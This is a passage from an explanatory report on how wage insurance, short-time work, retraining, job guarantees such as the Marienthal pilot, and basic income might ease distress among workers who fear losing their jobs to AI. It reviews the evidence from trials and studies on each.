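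Generous unemployment benefits can prolong unemployment because they stop when someone finds a job, whereas wage insurance starts only when someone takes one. Using data from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* that a programme's wage insurance and its training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

These studies measured work and pay, not distress, and they followed people who had already lost their jobs. Wage insurance could reassure people in work only if they knew about it and expected to qualify. The administrator in the example is twelve years too young to qualify, and the American programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) would create a state version in New York.

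### Making job loss less likely

Short-time work lets an employer cut hours instead of jobs. In Germany, the state replaces 60% of the take-home pay that workers lose, or 67% if they have children. Workers keep their colleagues, their routine and most of their income. But the shortage of work has to be temporary, so the scheme suits a recession better than automation that permanently removes work. Germany has a separate scheme for permanent cuts, in which redundant workers can spend up to a year with a "transfer company" that trains them and helps them find work. Neither scheme covers self-employed people or those in very small jobs.

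Laws that make dismissal difficult or expensive also reduce the chance of losing a job, at least for people who already have permanent contracts. But they may harm other workers, since Lepinteur found that France's higher layoff tax damaged the health of workers whose jobs it made less secure. Voßemer and colleagues found that stricter protection for permanent jobs did not change the gap in life satisfaction between temporary and permanent workers.

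Strict protection can also make employers more reluctant to hire, and it does not help young people who would have applied for payroll jobs that an employer no longer fills.

Governments could instead slow automation itself. In a tiered policy proposal, the AI company Anthropic supports regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. It argues that the rules must cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors.

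Cutting jobs more slowly can prevent layoffs even if the same number of jobs eventually disappears. Suppose an employer wants to cut eight of its twelve payroll administrator jobs, and one administrator leaves by choice each year. If it makes the cuts over two years, two people will have left and it must lay off six more. Over eight years, it doesn't have to lay anyone off.

However, the administrators might spend those eight years worrying. In Mikucka and colleagues' German data, each additional year of insecurity did some lasting harm. Slowing down would therefore help the administrators' mental health more if the employer also promised to cut jobs only as people left.

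### Retraining and employability

Retraining could help because workers with good job prospects elsewhere suffer less from job insecurity, as Green's Australian data showed. According to IZA World of Labor, insecurity harmed women's mental health up to two-thirds less when they were sure of finding an equally good job than when they had no hope of one. Carr and Chung note that good prospects protected less educated workers more, and cite similar results from Belgium.

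Most training courses could not come close to taking someone from no hope of finding an equally good job to complete certainty. Suppose a course raises the administrator's estimate of their chance of finding one from 30% to 50%. If the benefit is proportional to this estimate, the harm from insecurity falls from 80% to 67% of what it would be with no hope, a worthwhile reduction of about a sixth.

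A course also has to improve people's prospects before it can honestly reassure them. The best American evidence that retraining can do this comes from *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018), which covers 20 years of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Government investigators decided which groups of workers could join, and some were more lenient than others, so approval was partly luck. Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had faded by the end. They could also draw unemployment benefits for longer, so training may not explain all of the gain.

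Those workers had lost jobs to foreign competition and could move into industries that it did not threaten. It is harder to know which jobs AI will not threaten. If a payroll administrator retrains as a bookkeeper and then reads that AI can do bookkeeping, the course may have taken up a year of evenings without making them feel safer. Nursing might seem safer, but it requires years of study and a very different temperament. A course that leads to a specific vacancy would probably reassure people more than general advice to learn new skills.

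In Sweden, workers can get help before they lose their jobs. Unions and employers run job security councils, which employers fund with a small contribution based on their wage bill. When a member company announces layoffs, a council can give workers a coach and pay for short courses during their notice period. Most people who use the councils find new work within a year, but many, particularly experienced office workers, might have done so anyway. People on short temporary contracts often don't qualify.

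Since 2022, Sweden has also offered study grants to people who have worked for at least eight years. The grants replace up to 80% of their pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study, and applicants don't need to have received a layoff notice. An administrator who feared losing their job to AI could therefore choose to leave work and study, which might make them feel less powerless. Researchers could test this by comparing distress among applicants who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly missed out.

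### The JOBS II trial

Help with finding work can also protect mental health directly. In the early 1990s, psychologists at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial called JOBS II with 1,801 people who had recently lost their jobs. They invited about two-thirds to five half-day seminars over a week and sent the others a booklet on looking for work. In the seminars, people practised describing their skills, using contacts and handling interviews. They also planned how to respond to rejection, so that they would be less likely to give up.

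Two years later, people in the seminar group were more likely to have a job and had higher incomes than those in the booklet group. They also had fewer depressive symptoms and were less likely to have had an episode of major depression in the past year. In the first six months, the mental health benefit was mostly among people at high risk of depression, whom the psychologists had identified by their existing symptoms, money problems and lack of assertiveness.

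Only 54% of the people invited to the seminars attended. The psychologists compared everyone they invited with everyone they did not, which keeps the comparison fair but understates the benefit to those who attended. Part of the benefit probably came from finding work, since Sterud and colleagues found that people's symptoms generally improve when they get a job.

The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health tried something similar with people who still had jobs. It randomly assigned 718 employees in 17 organisations to group workshops on managing their careers or to printed information. Seven months later, the workshop group had fewer depressive symptoms. Younger employees and those who were already depressed or exhausted benefited most.

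This is the most encouraging evidence on reducing distress before any job is lost, but the researchers did not select people whose jobs were at risk. A workshop may help someone plan a career without helping them cope with the news that their occupation might disappear. An employer about to introduce payroll software could test whether workshops help people cope by offering them to a random half of its administrators.

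### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after the factory closed, Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, became the site of a job guarantee experiment. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the pilot, describe it and its results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

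Participants first had about eight weeks of training, with a plan for each person. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, childcare and renovation. They could propose their own projects, and people with health problems or caring duties got suitable tasks and hours. The pay was the minimum under collective agreements, around €1,500 a month, less than half the local average. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one after the training did.

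Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, many of the early group were working, while the late group had just begun training. The economists also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that did not offer guaranteed jobs. The table shows differences on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. An asterisk marks a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

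| Outcome | Early group compared with late group, 2021 | Late group compared with other towns, 2021 | Both groups compared with other towns, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahoda's six functions | +0.11* | +0.02 | +0.13* |
| Improvement in wellbeing | +0.13 | +0.14* | +0.18* |
| Social status | −0.01 | +0.12* | +0.13* |
| Freedom from anxiety | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| Freedom from depression | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

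The guaranteed jobs clearly provided more of the six things Jahoda thought people get from work. The biggest gain was in freedom from financial strain (0.20), so money accounts for some of the improvement. The other five, which Jahoda called latent functions, improved by about 0.09 on average. Those gains were clearest for social recognition and activity, and less certain for time structure, social contact and collective purpose.

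Anxiety and depression did not improve significantly, but the comparison between the early and late groups includes only 42 people. The true effect on anxiety could range from a worsening of 0.11 to an improvement of 0.21, and an improvement of that size would be larger than any difference in the table. The pilot therefore does not show whether a guaranteed job reduces psychological distress.

The late group's results are especially relevant to anticipation effects because its members did not yet have jobs but expected to start in about two months. They already reported higher status and more improvement in wellbeing than unemployed people in the other towns. Expecting to get a job could plausibly improve wellbeing if expecting to lose one can harm it. But the group had also begun training, so attention from trainers may have helped. Only about a third of the people contacted in the other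 towns answered the survey, compared with about three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl, and those who answered there may have been unusual.

Short-term unemployment did not rise under the job guarantee, so the new jobs apparently did not displace existing ones. People who had been unemployed for less than nine months found work at least as quickly as their counterparts in similar towns, so they don't appear to have stopped searching in order to wait for a guaranteed job. Spending on benefits and programmes was €1,092 a month per participant, 28% higher than in the other towns.

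Kasy and Lehner surveyed long-term unemployed people, but did not survey residents who had jobs and feared losing them. A job guarantee might comfort a payroll administrator who feared automation, because it would rule out years of unemployment. But the administrator would have to be out of work for nine months before getting a guaranteed job, and would then earn half of their old €3,000 salary.

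Some American politicians want to create jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. A House bill would pay for them by taxing AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The tax would depend on the unemployment rate. The bill offers people still in work at most the prospect of help later, and worried workers would have to trust that the jobs would be decent.

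### Basic income and the need for paid work

A basic income is a regular payment with no work requirement. In principle everyone would receive one, but most trials have paid it to small groups for a limited time. Their mental health results are mixed.

| Trial | Payment | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people for two years | Less distress than in the comparison group |
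| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes for three years | Less stress and distress in the first year, but no lasting improvement |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month to 122 people living alone for three years | Better mental health and life satisfaction |

The Finnish result is uncertain because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey. The American trial was larger and had much better response rates, so its finding that the benefit faded is more reliable. The German trial is the most relevant to fear of AI because most participants had jobs. The payments improved their lives, and they kept working about as much as the comparison group. But the trial was small, and the participants were all between 21 and 40 and knew that the payments would end.

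A basic income might make an insecure worker feel less powerless, because they could save it, pay for a course or turn down a bad job. The effect depends heavily on what the basic income replaces. If a government paid for it by abolishing unemployment benefits, a payroll administrator who had expected €1,500 a month in benefits might get only €600 in basic income, and would then have more to fear from losing their job.

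Money alone can't give people colleagues or a sense of being useful. The strongest evidence that this matters comes from an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, which Kasy and Lehner cite. Researchers gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Paid work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than money alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue without pay. However, the refugees had very little else to do in the camps, so work may have meant more to them than it would to people with friends nearby and other ways to spend their time.

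Many people were willing to work unpaid, which also suggests that much of the benefit came from the activity rather than the wage. Volunteering, caring for relatives or running a choir might therefore provide some of the same benefit. The homemakers in Paul and colleagues' meta-analysis had no clear shortage of the latent functions of employment. Status could also become less tied to paid work if AI left many people without it.

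Marienthal is a discouraging precedent because most of the men there did little with their free time, even though unemployment had become normal. But the original study can't show what they would have done with a decent income. The guaranteed jobs offered there ninety years later can't show the effect of income alone, because they provided money and work together.
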